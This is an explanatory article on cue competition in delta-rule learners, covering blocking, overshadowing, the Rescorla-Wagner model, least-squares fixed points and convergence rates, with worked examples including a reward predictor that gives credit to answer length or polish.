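# Cue competition in delta-rule learners: blocking, overexpectation and misattributed reward credit

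## How a delta-rule learner predicts reward

In cue competition, how much a learner learns about one signal depends on which other signals are present. A rat that hears a tone before each delivery of food learns to expect food when it hears the tone. If a light always comes on with the tone, the rat may learn less about the tone, even though food has followed it just as often. Psychologists first studied such effects in animal conditioning, a line of research that began with Ivan Pavlov. The most influential mathematical account dates from 1972, but its central formula had already appeared in a 1960 engineering report on a machine that sorted simple patterns.

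That formula, the delta rule, applies to any learner that predicts reward by adding up contributions from several signals, whether the learner is an animal or a computer program that scores written answers by the reward they are likely to earn. The rule determines how much each signal contributes to the prediction, and it can give a large share to a signal that merely accompanied what the reward was meant to track.

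### Cues, weights and the prediction error

A cue is any feature of the input that can be present or absent, such as a tone for a rat or the length of an answer for a scoring program. A trial is one learning event, in which the learner meets a set of cues and then either receives a reward or doesn't. Two or more cues on the same trial form a compound. Psychologists usually call the cue a conditioned stimulus and the reward an unconditioned stimulus. The same equations apply when the unconditioned stimulus is unpleasant, such as the electric shock used in many of the classic experiments.

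The learner stores one number for each cue, the cue's weight. To predict reward, it adds the weights of the cues present. Then the reward arrives or fails to arrive, and the learner corrects the weights by some fraction of its mistake. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, writes this in vector form. Let **x** be the list of cues on a trial, with 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, let **w** be the list of weights, and let r be the reward:

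v = **w** · **x** (the summed prediction)

δ = r − v (the prediction error)

**w** ← **w** + α δ **x** (the correction)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error goes into each correction. An absent cue has a 0 in **x**, so its weight does not change. The weights of all the cues that are present are corrected using the same δ, the "shared prediction error". A positive error raises these weights and a negative error lowers them. If the error is zero, the weights do not change, however large the reward is. A cue that repeatedly accompanies the absence of an otherwise predicted reward can end with a negative weight, and psychologists call such a cue a conditioned inhibitor.

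A cue's credit is the part of the predicted reward that the learner assigns to that cue. If the learner predicts reward by adding the weights of the cues present, a cue's credit is its weight.

### Two cues with one error, and with two

Suppose a reward predictor scores answers by two cues, whether the answer is correct (C) and whether it is long (L). Every training answer is both correct and long and earns a reward of 1. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2.

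On the first trial the summed prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so each weight rises by 0.2 × 1, to 0.2. On the second trial the prediction is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the error is 0.6, so each weight rises by 0.12, to 0.32. On the third trial the prediction is 0.64 and the error is 0.36. Each error is 0.6 times the one before, so the summed prediction approaches 1. Because the two weights start equal and always receive the same correction, each approaches 0.5.

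A learner could instead compute a separate error for each cue, comparing the reward with the weight of C alone when it corrects C, and with the weight of L alone when it corrects L. Its first trial is identical. On the second trial, each cue's error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so each weight rises by 0.16, to 0.36. The weights keep rising until each matches the full reward.

| Trials completed | Shared error: each weight | Shared error: sum | Separate errors: each weight | Separate errors: sum |
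|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.784 | 0.488 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.870 | 0.590 | 1.181 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.994 | 0.893 | 1.785 |
| In the limit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the second learner added its weights to score a compound, it would predict a reward of 2 for answers that have only ever earned 1. More training would not help, because neither of its errors involves the sum. It has learned the average reward on trials where C was present and, separately, on trials where L was present. Both averages may be accurate, but their sum is not a valid prediction of the compound's reward.

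All cue competition in delta-rule learners comes from this difference between separate and shared errors. With separate errors, the correction to L depends only on the reward and the weight of L, so C cannot affect it. With a shared error, the weight of C enters the correction to L through the sum, so any reward that C already predicts is no longer available to L.

### Why Rescorla and Wagner summed the predictions

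The separate-error learner follows an equation that the behaviourist Clark Hull and others had long used to describe how a conditioned association grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Sharp, 2024) compares this equation with its successor. In the older equation, a cue's strength changes by a fraction of the gap between the maximum strength and that cue's own current strength. This fits the view that pairing is what matters, so the animal will associate the tone with food if food follows it often enough.

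In the late 1960s, several laboratories got results that this view could not explain. Robert Rescorla found that a cue did not become conditioned if the unconditioned stimulus was just as likely without it, however often the two occurred together. Allan Wagner and his colleagues at Yale reported another case in which pairing taught animals little about a cue. At McMaster University, Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking, in which a new cue gains little credit because another cue presented with it already predicts the outcome. According to *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996), most psychologists had explained earlier findings of this sort by selective attention: an animal that attends to a light, for example, misses a tone. Some of Kamin's results did not fit that explanation, and he suggested instead that animals learn about an event only to the extent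 that it is surprising.

Rescorla's finding is connected to blocking, even though his procedure seemed to involve only one cue. LoLordo (2021), in *Robert A. Rescorla*, explains that the experimental chamber is itself a cue, and it is present throughout. A session in which shocks are as likely without the tone as with it is therefore a mixture of trials with the chamber alone and trials with the chamber plus the tone. The chamber comes to predict the shocks by itself, so the tone adds nothing to the prediction. On this reading, an animal can behave as though it had calculated a correlation when it has only corrected its weights one trial at a time. LoLordo notes that Rescorla never claimed that animals directly grasp the correlation.

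Rescorla and Wagner presented their model at a conference at McMaster in May 1969. The standard statement of it, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, appeared in the book that came out of the conference. In their notation, V is the strength of a cue's association (its weight), and the change in V for a cue X on a trial is

ΔV_X = α_X β (λ − ΣV)

Here ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present. The other symbols require some care, because α no longer stands for the whole learning rate:

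- α_X is the salience of cue X, which sets how fast its weight changes for a given error. A loud tone would have a higher value than a faint one.
- β is a rate that depends on the reward. Navarro, in *RW1972*, a guide to software that simulates the model, allows one value of β for trials with the reward and another for trials without it.
- λ is the maximum strength that the reward can support. It grows with the intensity of the reward, and it is usually zero when no reward comes.

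If every cue has the same salience and β never varies, the product α_X β is the single learning rate of the vector form, and λ corresponds to r. In the example, the weights of C and L are now 0.32 each. If a correct and long answer then goes unrewarded, the maximum strength λ is 0, the error is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64, and each weight falls by 0.128 to 0.192.

The summed term was a small change to the older equation, but it made an attentional explanation of blocking unnecessary. The animal may hear the second cue clearly and still learn nothing about it, because there is no error left to correct. In *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (2003), Rescorla called the model oversimplified "and even demonstrably incorrect in many ways". The shared error implies, for example, that two cues reinforced together should undergo exactly the same change, but some of his own experiments suggested that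 they do not always do so. A program that follows the delta rule certainly uses a shared error, because it is part of the code.

### The same rule as gradient descent

The delta rule is also a standard method of reducing error, and two lines are enough to show it. Take half the squared error on a trial as the quantity to reduce, and ask how it changes with the weight of cue i:

E = ½ (r − Σ wⱼxⱼ)²

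−∂E/∂wᵢ = (r − Σ wⱼxⱼ) xᵢ = δ xᵢ

The second line gives the direction in which a small change in the weight reduces the squared error fastest. The delta rule takes a step of size α in that direction. If cues differ in salience, their steps differ in size, but each weight still moves in a direction that reduces the squared error. If β differs between rewarded and unrewarded trials, the learner in effect counts errors on one kind of trial more heavily.

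Cues compete under the delta rule because it treats the *sum* of their weights as the prediction and so has only one error to reduce. Gradient descent alone does not produce this competition, since the separate-error learner also performs gradient descent, on the sum of the squared errors that the cues make individually. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe the delta rule as an iterative form of linear regression. In those terms, the shared-error learner fits one regression on all the cues together, and the separate-error learner fits a one-variable regression for each cue.

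Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described this rule in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960), twelve years before the psychologists' chapter. Their machine, Adaline, was the size of a lunch pail and had sixteen toggle switches arranged in a square. An operator set the switches to form a crude letter, used another switch to give the desired output, and read the error from a meter. The machine had seventeen weights, one for each of the sixteen switches and one for an input that was always on. The operator adjusted each weight to reduce the error by one seventeenth of its original size, so after all seventeen adjustments the error for that pattern was zero. When the operator went back to an earlier pattern, its error was usually small but no longer exactly zero, because every pattern used the same weights.

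Adaline coded a switch in the off position as −1, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner conditioning model codes an absent cue as 0. Every weight in Adaline therefore changed on every pattern, while in the conditioning model only the weights of the cues that are present change. The formula is the same, and Siegel and Allan describe the two rules as mathematically equivalent. Engineers also call it the least-mean-squares rule.

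When n cues are present and the learner corrects each one's weight at rate α, the summed prediction changes by nα times the error. Two cues at a rate of 0.2 remove 40 per cent of the error on each trial, and seventeen inputs at a rate of one seventeenth remove all of it in one trial. Ten cues at 0.2 would overshoot. From zero weights and a reward of 1, the prediction would jump to 2, fall back to 0 and keep alternating. For this reason the least-mean-squares rule has limits on its learning rate, as Gershman notes. If the correction does not overshoot, the learner comes to predict the reward in fewer trials with many cues than with one cue at the same rate, and each cue ends with less of the credit.

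### What a weight means

A cue's "credit" is only the amount that its presence adds to the predicted reward, so a weight of 0.5 for L means that L adds 0.5. The learner has not worked out which cue earned the reward. If the people who gave the rewards had cared only about correctness, the training trials would have been the same, and length would still have ended with half the credit. Weights of 1 for C and 0 for L, or of 0 for C and 1 for L, would have predicted every one of those trials equally well. The even split results from equal starting weights and equal learning rates, and is not evidence of what caused the reward.

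Gershman points out that the model keeps a single estimate of each weight and no record of how uncertain it is, so a weight of 0.5 could come from ten trials or ten thousand. Researchers cannot observe an animal's weights directly. Navarro notes that the model does not specify how weights turn into behaviour, and researchers generally assume only that a higher predicted reward produces more responding. It is therefore easier to show in an experiment that one cue has more credit than another than to show how much more.

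Psychologists have also applied the model to people's causal judgments, which makes it easy to confuse credit with causal judgment. In some of the studies that Siegel and Allan review, participants read about foods that a fictitious patient had eaten and the allergic reactions that followed, and then judged how the two were related. Their judgments showed blocking, much as conditioned responses do in animals. People's opinions about what goes with what may depend partly on something like these weights. If so, the opinions would be subject to the same accidents of training, because the weights hold no information about what would happen if one cue appeared without the other. The predictor in the example had no long wrong answers in its training, and it would give one a score of 0.5.

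## Where the weights settle

If the predictor in the last example had also been trained on a few long wrong answers, its weights would have changed by an amount that depends on the reward those answers received. For a given mixture of trials, a short calculation gives a delta-rule learner's final weights without simulating each trial.

### The fixed point

Suppose that trials arrive in random order and that each kind of trial keeps the same probability throughout. The correction on any one trial is α δ **x**. Write E[·] for the average over trials. At weights **w**, the average correction is

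E[α δ **x**] = α E[(r − **w** · **x**) **x**] = α (E[r**x**] − E[**xx**ᵀ] **w**)

The weights have no tendency to move when this is zero:

E[**xx**ᵀ] **w** = E[r**x**]

Here **xx**ᵀ is a table of the pairwise products of the cues. If cues are coded 1 and 0, the average table holds the share of trials on which each pair of cues occurs together, with the share for each single cue on the diagonal. The right-hand side holds, for each cue, the average of the reward multiplied by the cue's presence. The equation requires that, for every cue, the errors average zero across the trials containing that cue, although the learner can still be wrong on every trial.

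Each correction is a step down the gradient of the squared error, so the average correction is zero where the average squared error is lowest. The error surface has no higher local minima, so every solution of the equation is a least-squares solution.

Differences in salience do not change the solutions, because they only multiply each cue's equation by a constant. A difference in β between rewarded and unrewarded trials can change them. If β is twice as large on rewarded trials, the weight of a single cue that earns a reward of 1 on half of its trials and 0 on the rest settles at 2/3. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, notes that researchers often assume such a difference, but most of the model's well-known predictions about the end of training do not depend on it. The calculations below keep β constant.

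With one cue, the weight settles at ΔP, the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without it, as LibreTexts' *What Do Output Unit Activities Represent?* shows. Griffiths, Danks and Tenenbaum, in *Dynamic Causal Learning*, reanalyse an experiment in which people saw a series of tanks, some of them camouflaged, and judged whether camouflage made a tank more or less likely to be destroyed. In one condition, 75 per cent of the camouflaged tanks were destroyed and 25 per cent of the others. If the general setting is treated as a cue that is present on every trial, it has to predict 0.25 by itself when there is no camouflage. Setting and camouflage together have to predict 0.75, so camouflage gets a weight of 0.5. This depends on the setting having a weight of its own. Otherwise, camouflage would have to predict the outcome alone and its weight would settle at 0.75.

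In another condition, 75 per cent of the tanks were destroyed whether or not they had camouflage. People at first rated camouflage as somewhat harmful, but their ratings then fell towards zero. The delta rule produces a similarly shaped curve. Camouflage and setting share the credit for the first few losses. The trials without camouflage then raise the weight of the setting until it accounts for the losses by itself, and the weight of camouflage falls towards zero.

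Solving for the end point also works for some other learning models. In *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations*, Ghirlanda (2018) introduces a method for analyzing the Rescorla-Wagner model and two competing models without simulating learning.

### Three training sets for the same predictor

The earlier predictor scores answers by correctness (C) and length (L). In the first training set, long correct answers earn 1 and long wrong answers earn 0. The error on the wrong answers is zero only if L has a weight of 0, and the error on the correct ones is zero only if the two weights add up to 1. So C gets a weight of 1 and L gets 0. The proportions of correct and wrong answers don't affect these weights, as long as both kinds keep appearing.

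Suppose the weights of L and C both start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. For a long wrong answer, the learner predicts 0.5 and the reward is 0, so L falls to 0.4. C is absent, so its weight doesn't change. For a long correct answer, the learner then predicts 0.9 and the reward is 1. The error is 0.1, so both weights rise by 0.02, to 0.42 for L and 0.52 for C. Credit moves from L to C because wrong answers lower only L, while correct answers restore the total by raising both weights.

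In the second set, long wrong answers earn 0.5 on average, perhaps because a hurried rater accepts half of them. L has to predict 0.5 by itself, and C supplies the other 0.5. This time the data require the even split, and the learner would converge to it from any starting weights.

The third set, from the previous section, contains only long correct answers, which always earn 1. Every entry of E[**xx**ᵀ] is 1, so both rows of the fixed-point equation give the same condition, that the weights of C and L add up to 1. Any pair with that sum is a solution, even 3 and −2. In *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, Yuille (2005) gives the general condition that the average weights have a unique fixed point if the matrix is invertible, which this one is not.

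A particular learner still ends somewhere. If its steps are small enough for it to converge, it ends at the solution closest to its starting weights. The proof needs only the form of the correction. Call the starting weights **w**₀ and the end point **u**. Every correction is a multiple of the **x** on that trial, so the total change **u** − **w**₀ is a sum of multiples of the cue patterns that occurred in training. Let **v** be any other solution. Both satisfy the fixed-point equation, so E[**xx**ᵀ](**v** − **u**) = 0. Multiplying from the left by (**v** − **u**)ᵀ gives

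E[((**v** − **u**) · **x**)²] = 0

An average of squares can be zero only if every square is zero. The difference **v** − **u** is therefore at right angles to every cue pattern in the training, and so to **u** − **w**₀, which is made up of those patterns. By Pythagoras,

|**v** − **w**₀|² = |**v** − **u**|² + |**u** − **w**₀|²

and **v** is farther from the start than **u** is.

With weights of 0.4 for C and 0 for L at the start, the sum is 0.6 short, the two cues divide the shortfall equally, and the learner ends at 0.7 and 0.3. If C starts at 1 and L at 0, nothing changes, which is why the order of training can matter so much. (If the saliences differ, the more salient cue takes more of the shortfall, and "closest" refers to a distance that allows for this.)

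A learner that starts from zero spreads credit evenly over cues that always occur together, so how a designer codes the input affects the result. Suppose the predictor records length twice, as a word count above some limit and as a page count above some limit, and the two always agree. If it trains only on long correct answers, correctness and the two length cues each get a third of the credit, so length now has two thirds in total. Credit is also split in the second training set if the setting gets its own weight. Length and the setting are both present on every trial there, so they share the baseline of 0.5 and each ends with 0.25. The training rewards in that set give no reason to credit length over the mere fact that there was an answer.

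### Weights as differences with the other cues held fixed

In the first two training sets, the weight of C is the average reward of long correct answers minus the average reward of long wrong ones. Psychologists call this a conditional contrast, the difference that a cue makes while the other cues stay the same. A cue has one conditional contrast for each combination of the other cues, and these contrasts can differ. A contrast is undefined if either group being compared never occurs. Length has no defined contrast in any of the three sets, because none contains a short answer.

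Danks (2003), in *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, related the end points of learning to these contrasts. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary, the rule converges to a cue's conditional contrast if at least one of that cue's contrasts is defined and all the defined ones are equal.

As stated, that condition is slightly too weak. Suppose that the setting alone earns 0, that each of three cues added to it singly earns 0, that all three together earn 1, and that these five kinds of trial are equally common. Pairs of cues never occur, so the only defined contrasts are between the setting alone and the setting plus one cue, and these all equal zero. Yet the least-squares weights are 0.375 for each cue and −0.25 for the setting. The result certainly holds if a single set of weights reproduces the average reward of every combination that occurs. Two combinations that differ in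 one cue then differ in predicted reward by that cue's weight, and they differ in average reward by the same amount because the predictions match the averages.

Cheng approached the same question through experimental design. She calls a design nested if the combinations grow by adding cues, as in *a*, *ab*, *abc*. In such a design, the weight of *b* is the average reward of *ab* minus that of *a*, and the weight of *c* is the average reward of *abc* minus that of *ab*. A nested design can also branch, as in *a*, *ab*, *ac*, if the shared part also occurs on its own.

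The design *a*, *ab*, *bc* is not nested. If the reward is 0.5 for *a* and 1 for each compound, every cue ends with a weight of 0.5. The weight of *b* reflects a direct comparison, since *ab* and *a* differ only in *b*. No comparison isolates *c*, because *c* never occurs without *b* and *b* never occurs alone. Its weight comes from subtracting the 0.5 that *b* adds to *a* from the reward for *bc*, which leaves 0.5 for *c*. This assumes that contributions add up in the same way in every compound, and no training trial could test that assumption.

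Even when all the combinations occur, a cue's weight can match none of its contrasts. If two cues appear in a constant setting and reward comes only when both are present, the contrast for the first cue is 1 when the second is present and 0 when it is absent. With all four combinations equally common, each cue gets a weight of 0.5 and the setting gets −0.25. The 0.5 is an average of the two contrasts that depends on how often each combination occurs. If the second cue is instead present on 90 trials with the first cue and 10 without it, and absent on 50 of each, the average changes. Least squares weights each contrast by the number of trials with the first cue times the number without it, divided by their sum. This gives 9 for the contrast of 1 and 25 for the contrast of 0, so the first cue's weight falls to 9/34, or about 0.26, although the contrasts themselves are unchanged.

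Cheng proved that, for this design (the setting alone, each cue alone and both cues together), the rule gives conditional contrasts when a cue's contrast is the same whether or not the other cue is present. Many experiments on human judgment meet that condition. Researchers had used them to compare the Rescorla-Wagner model with the simple ΔP of each cue and had counted the results in favour of the model. Cheng pointed out, as Melz and colleagues had in 1993, that the results equally support the view that people calculate conditional contrasts, because the two accounts make the same predictions in nearly all of these experiments.

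Baker, Vallee-Tourangeau and Murphy (2000), in *Asymptotic judgment of cause in a relative validity paradigm*, tested the delta rule and conditional contrasts after long training. Participants played a video game in which tanks crossed a minefield. Camouflage raised a tank's chance of safety from 25 to 75 per cent, and a spotter plane flew over some of the tanks. In one condition, the plane appeared on every safe trip and on no other. The plane predicts safety perfectly, so camouflage makes no difference once the plane is taken into account. At the delta rule's fixed point, the plane has a weight of 1, and camouflage and the setting have weights of 0. In a second condition, the plane appeared on exactly the trips that ended in an explosion. The setting's weight settles at 1, the plane's at −1, and camouflage's again at 0. Participants rated camouflage lower in both conditions than when the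 plane was uninformative, and the difference persisted through 120 trials. But the reduction was larger when the plane signalled safety, whereas both accounts predict that the reductions will eventually be equal.

*Cue Competition Effects* (Busemeyer, Myung and McDaniel, 1993) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the fixed point. If two cues are statistically independent and the setting has its own weight, each cue's least-squares weight depends only on how that cue varies with the reward, so making the other cue more valid should not change it. But when people did a prediction task with independent cues, a more valid second cue reduced the effect of the first. Some of the competition in human judgment must therefore have another source or arise before learning has settled.

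Even when a weight equals a conditional contrast, it may be a poor measure of a cause. Cheng describes a skin test in which a doctor scratched her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out everywhere, and it turned out that Cheng was allergic to scratches. Scratching alone produced hives, and scratching plus any food produced hives, so a delta-rule learner would give 1 to the scratch and 0 to every food. The sensible conclusion is that the test cannot tell. Cheng's alternative measure divides the contrast by the room left for improvement:

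causal power = ΔP / (1 − probability of the effect without the cue)

For the foods this is 0/0, which is undefined. People expressed uncertainty about such a cue when experimenters gave them a way to. Without that option, they rated it about midway between "cause" and "not a cause", whereas a delta-rule learner would have ended at zero.

The difference also appears in less extreme cases. Suppose two causes each independently produce an effect half the time, so together they produce it 75 per cent of the time. No pair of weights fits 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, each weight settles at about 0.42. Yuille shows that a variant of the rule, which changes a cue's weight only on trials where the other cue is absent, recovers the correct 0.5. Because the variant learns nothing from trials where both cues are present, it shows no cue competition.

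### How fast, and how steadily

The fixed point is of practical use only if the learner gets there. Write **e** for the distance between the average weights and the fixed point. Each trial changes this distance, on average, to

(I − α E[**xx**ᵀ]) **e**

where I leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The matrix E[**xx**ᵀ] has certain directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks. The factor for each direction is the eigenvalue λ. The error along an eigenvector therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − αλ on each trial, and the average weights converge if

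α < 2 / λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of zero, nothing ever changes. In the third training set, this is the direction that takes credit from L and gives the same amount to C.

Yuille adds that the average can converge while the individual learner does not. Suppose ten cues always occur together, on half of all trials, and the learning rate α is 0.3. When the cues are present, the learner overshoots and turns an error of 1 into −2; otherwise the error stays at 1. Averaged over many learners, the error moves closer to zero, from 1 to −0.5, but the squared error rises from 1 to 2.5 and keeps growing. A safer condition is that α times the largest number of cues on any trial is less than 2.

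A constant learning rate also leaves a lasting fluctuation when reward is noisy. For a cue that always occurs alone, with reward variance σ², the variance of the weight settles at

σ² α / (2 − α)

and Yuille derives the same expression for the two weights in his variant rule. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, σ² is 0.25. At a learning rate of 0.2, the weight keeps wandering around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. At a rate of 0.02 this falls to 0.05, but learning takes roughly ten times as long. To remove the fluctuation altogether, the learning rate has to decline during training. A rate of 1 on the first trial, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on turns the weight of this single cue into the running average of its rewards.

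When two cues nearly always occur together, credit can stay in the wrong place for a long time although the fixed point is right. Suppose 99 per cent of training answers are long and correct and earn 1, while 1 per cent are long and wrong and earn 0. As in the first training set, the fixed point is 1 for C and 0 for L. The matrix is

E[**xx**ᵀ] = [0.99, 0.99; 0.99, 1]

with eigenvalues of about 1.985 and 0.005. The large one belongs to a direction in which both weights rise together, and the small one to a direction in which one rises while the other falls. The learner therefore corrects the split about 400 times more slowly than it learns the total. At a learning rate of 0.2 and from zero weights, the average course is as follows.

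| Trials completed | Weight of C | Weight of L | Squared error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.001% |

After ten trials, the predictor has removed more than 99 per cent of its squared error but still predicts about half as much reward for a long wrong answer as for a correct one. Someone watching only the training error would see little reason to continue. The weight of L then takes about 700 trials to halve, and only the seven or so long wrong answers among them provide information about the split. A higher learning rate could shorten this at most about fivefold, because the rate must stay below 1 when two cues are present. Changing the mixture of answers has a larger effect. If half the answers were long and wrong, the smaller eigenvalue would be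 0.19, and the error in the split would halve about every 18 trials.

Slow correction might also account for some human judgments that contradict the fixed point. In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, camouflaged tanks survived half the time and uncamouflaged ones never did, and the plane was again present on exactly the trips that ended in an explosion. The weights settle at 1 for the setting, −1 for the plane and 0 for camouflage, but participants rated camouflage higher than they did when the plane was uninformative. Baker and colleagues had seen this in earlier work with 40 trials, and they noted that it matches what the delta rule predicts before the weights settle. Camouflage is present on every safe trip, so it gains credit early and loses it later.

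They therefore extended training to 120 trials, and the high ratings largely persisted. With the learning rate of 0.35 used in their simulations and half the tanks camouflaged, the slowest part of the error halves about every 40 trials, so only an eighth should have remained after 120. People may learn more slowly than the simulation did, but such a lasting effect is evidence against the rule as a full account of human judgment. Baker and colleagues found that John Pearce's model, in which animals and people learn about whole compounds of cues, fitted more of their results.

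### When the intended cue is a noisy measurement

More training corrects misplaced credit that results from slow learning. Credit can also be misplaced because the learner receives only a measurement of what earned the reward, and more training does not correct for a measurement that may be poor.

Let the reward equal the quality of an answer, and let quality vary around an average of 0 with a variance of 1. The cues now take any value, where before they were only present or absent. The fixed-point equation is the same. The intended cue is a checker's estimate of quality, equal to true quality plus random noise of variance 1. The other cue is a proxy, say a measure of polish, which in the training data happens to follow quality more closely: it equals quality plus independent noise of variance 0.5. The average square of each cue is 1 plus its noise, the average product of the two cues is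 1, and so is the average product of each cue with the reward. With the intended cue first, the equation reads

2w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 1

The solution is 0.25 for the intended cue and 0.5 for the proxy. Even with unlimited data and enough time to reach its unique fixed point, the learner gives the proxy twice as much credit as the intended cue.

This weighting is correct for prediction. Each cue gets credit in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The intended cue has a precision of 1 and the proxy a precision of 2. Quality itself varies around its average with a variance of 1, which adds another 1 to the total. Dividing each cue's precision by the total of 4 gives a weight of 0.25 for the intended cue and 0.5 for the proxy. With both cues, the average squared error is 0.25, and ignoring the proxy would double it to 0.5.

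Comparing answers with the other cue held fixed would not expose the problem either. Among answers with the same checker estimate, the more polished ones are better on average, because answers with equal estimates can still differ in quality. Polish therefore helps predict quality, given what the learner can observe. But if someone polished an answer by one unit without improving it, the predicted reward would rise by 0.5 and the true quality would not change.

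The split depends on how well each cue is measured. If the variance of the noise in the checker's estimate is reduced from 1 to 0.1, the weights settle at about 0.77 for the intended cue and 0.15 for the proxy. The proxy's weight falls to zero only when the checker is perfect.

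## Overshadowing: how cues trained together divide credit

A delta-rule learner that starts from zero splits credit evenly among cues that always occur together, provided it learns about every cue equally fast. Real cues seldom meet this condition. A faint tone that always accompanies a bright light may end with very little credit, although it would have received all of the credit if trained alone. Psychologists call this loss overshadowing.

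### Each cue's share

Let αᵢ be the salience of cue i and β the rate that depends on the reward, as in the Rescorla-Wagner equation. Suppose that every cue is present on every trial and every weight starts at zero. Each correction to cue i is αᵢβ times the shared error, so after t trials

wᵢ = αᵢ β (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₜ)

Everything after αᵢ is the same for all the cues. Their weights therefore stay in proportion to their saliences throughout training. Once the weights add up to the reward r, each cue has

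wᵢ = r αᵢ / Σ αⱼ

Suppose a strong cue has a salience of 0.2 and a weak one 0.02, with β and the reward both equal to 1. The table compares training each cue alone with training the two as a compound.

| Trials completed | Weak cue alone | Weak cue in compound | Strong cue alone | Strong cue in compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.672 | 0.647 |
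| 10 | 0.183 | 0.083 | 0.893 | 0.833 |
| 50 | 0.636 | 0.091 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.091 | 1 | 0.909 |

One trial produces no overshadowing, because the first error equals the full reward with or without a companion cue. After that, the strong cue removes most of the error before the weak cue can gain much credit. Between the 10th and 50th trials, the weak cue gains about 0.45 when trained alone but less than 0.01 in the compound. The strong cue loses only a little credit to the weak cue.

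According to Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, Wagner and Rescorla proposed that a cue's salience depends on its intensity. They accepted that experience could also change salience, but gave no formula for how. Animals that have repeatedly met a cue without consequence are slow to learn about it later. If that experience lowers the cue's salience, a familiar tone should get less credit than an equally intense but unfamiliar light when the two are trained together.

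### Input scale and duplicate cues

In a computer program, the numerical size of an input acts as its salience. The earlier predictor scores answers by correctness and length and trains only on long correct answers, which all earn 1. If the designer codes correctness as 1 and length as 2, and uses the same learning rate for both, the weight of length rises twice as fast, because the vector form of the delta rule multiplies each correction by the cue's input value. The prediction then multiplies that weight by the input value of 2, so the contribution of length to the predicted reward grows four times as fast as that of correctness.

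Starting from zero, the weights settle at 0.4 for length and 0.2 for correctness. Length contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the prediction, so it has 4/5 of the credit. In general, a cue coded s times as large has s² times the salience. A tenfold change of units would give length 100 times the salience of correctness and leave correctness with less than 1 per cent of the credit. (The learning rate would also have to be lower, since its product with the sum of the squared inputs must stay below 2.)

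Scale has this effect only because many ways of dividing credit between the cues fit the training answers equally well. If the training set also included long wrong answers, scale would affect only how quickly each cue's credit settles.

Redundant cues take credit from the intended cue even if none is especially salient. If the intended cue always occurs with k redundant cues of the same salience, it keeps 1/(k + 1) of the credit, so with nine it keeps a tenth. To keep half, it would need as much salience as the other nine combined, which means an input value three times as large as each of theirs.

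The way a designer combines duplicate cues also changes how credit is divided. If a predictor has three identical length cues, each coded 1, and one correctness cue, the length cues together get 3/4 of the credit. If the designer adds the length cues into a single input of 3, that input has a salience of 9 and gets 9/10. If the designer averages them, the single input is 1 and gets half. The predictor has the same information about each answer in all three cases.

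Overshadowing also occurs in networks with more complicated units. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) models neurons with two compartments. One receives the reward signal, while the other adds up inputs from the cues and from other neurons. The connections to the second compartment change to reduce the difference between the neuron's firing rate and the rate those inputs predict. Cues that are active together therefore share an error within each neuron, and no central part of the network has to add up their predictions. Vafidis and Rangel report that the model reproduces overshadowing and the effects of salience. This makes it plausible that a brain could compute a shared error, although it isn't evidence that animals' brains do so this way.

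### Overshadowing in animals

Ivan Pavlov reported overshadowing in his 1927 book on conditioning. After he trained two cues as a compound, each alone produced a weaker response than it would have after separate training. The delta rule gives this result for any pair of cues, but later experimenters did not always find it.

Theodor (1965) varied the intensity of one cue in a compound and kept the other constant. The experiment used the conditioned emotional response, in which a signal for shock interrupts what an animal is doing. The rate at which the animals learned about the compound depended on the intensity of the varied cue, as expected if the saliences of the two cues add. But overshadowing occurred only when one cue conditioned much more slowly than the other. Theodor concluded that the usual result was summation, which Clark Hull's older theory predicts. In that theory, each cue gains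 strength independently, and the strengths add.

The delta rule easily explains why a much weaker cue loses the most. In the table, the weak cue's final loss is 91 per cent and the strong cue's is 9 per cent. But two equally salient cues should each lose half, and it is less clear why experimenters would miss that. Training may have been too short. With saliences of 0.1, each cue has a weight of 0.34 after five trials in a compound, compared with 0.41 after five trials alone, and that difference could be hard to detect. Alternatively, half the full weight may be enough to stop the animal's behaviour completely, so a cue with the full weight could not produce a larger response. Because the model does not specify how weights turn into behaviour, a failure to find overshadowing is only weak evidence against the model.

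The opposite effect, called potentiation, is a more serious problem for the Rescorla-Wagner model. Animals that smell an odour before they become ill sometimes learn a *stronger* aversion to it if a distinctive taste accompanied it. *Psychology 435*, a University of Louisiana course page, notes that the model predicts the reverse. Different saliences would not help, because if the weights start at zero and the learner doesn't overshoot, the taste can only reduce the error from which the animal learns about the odour.

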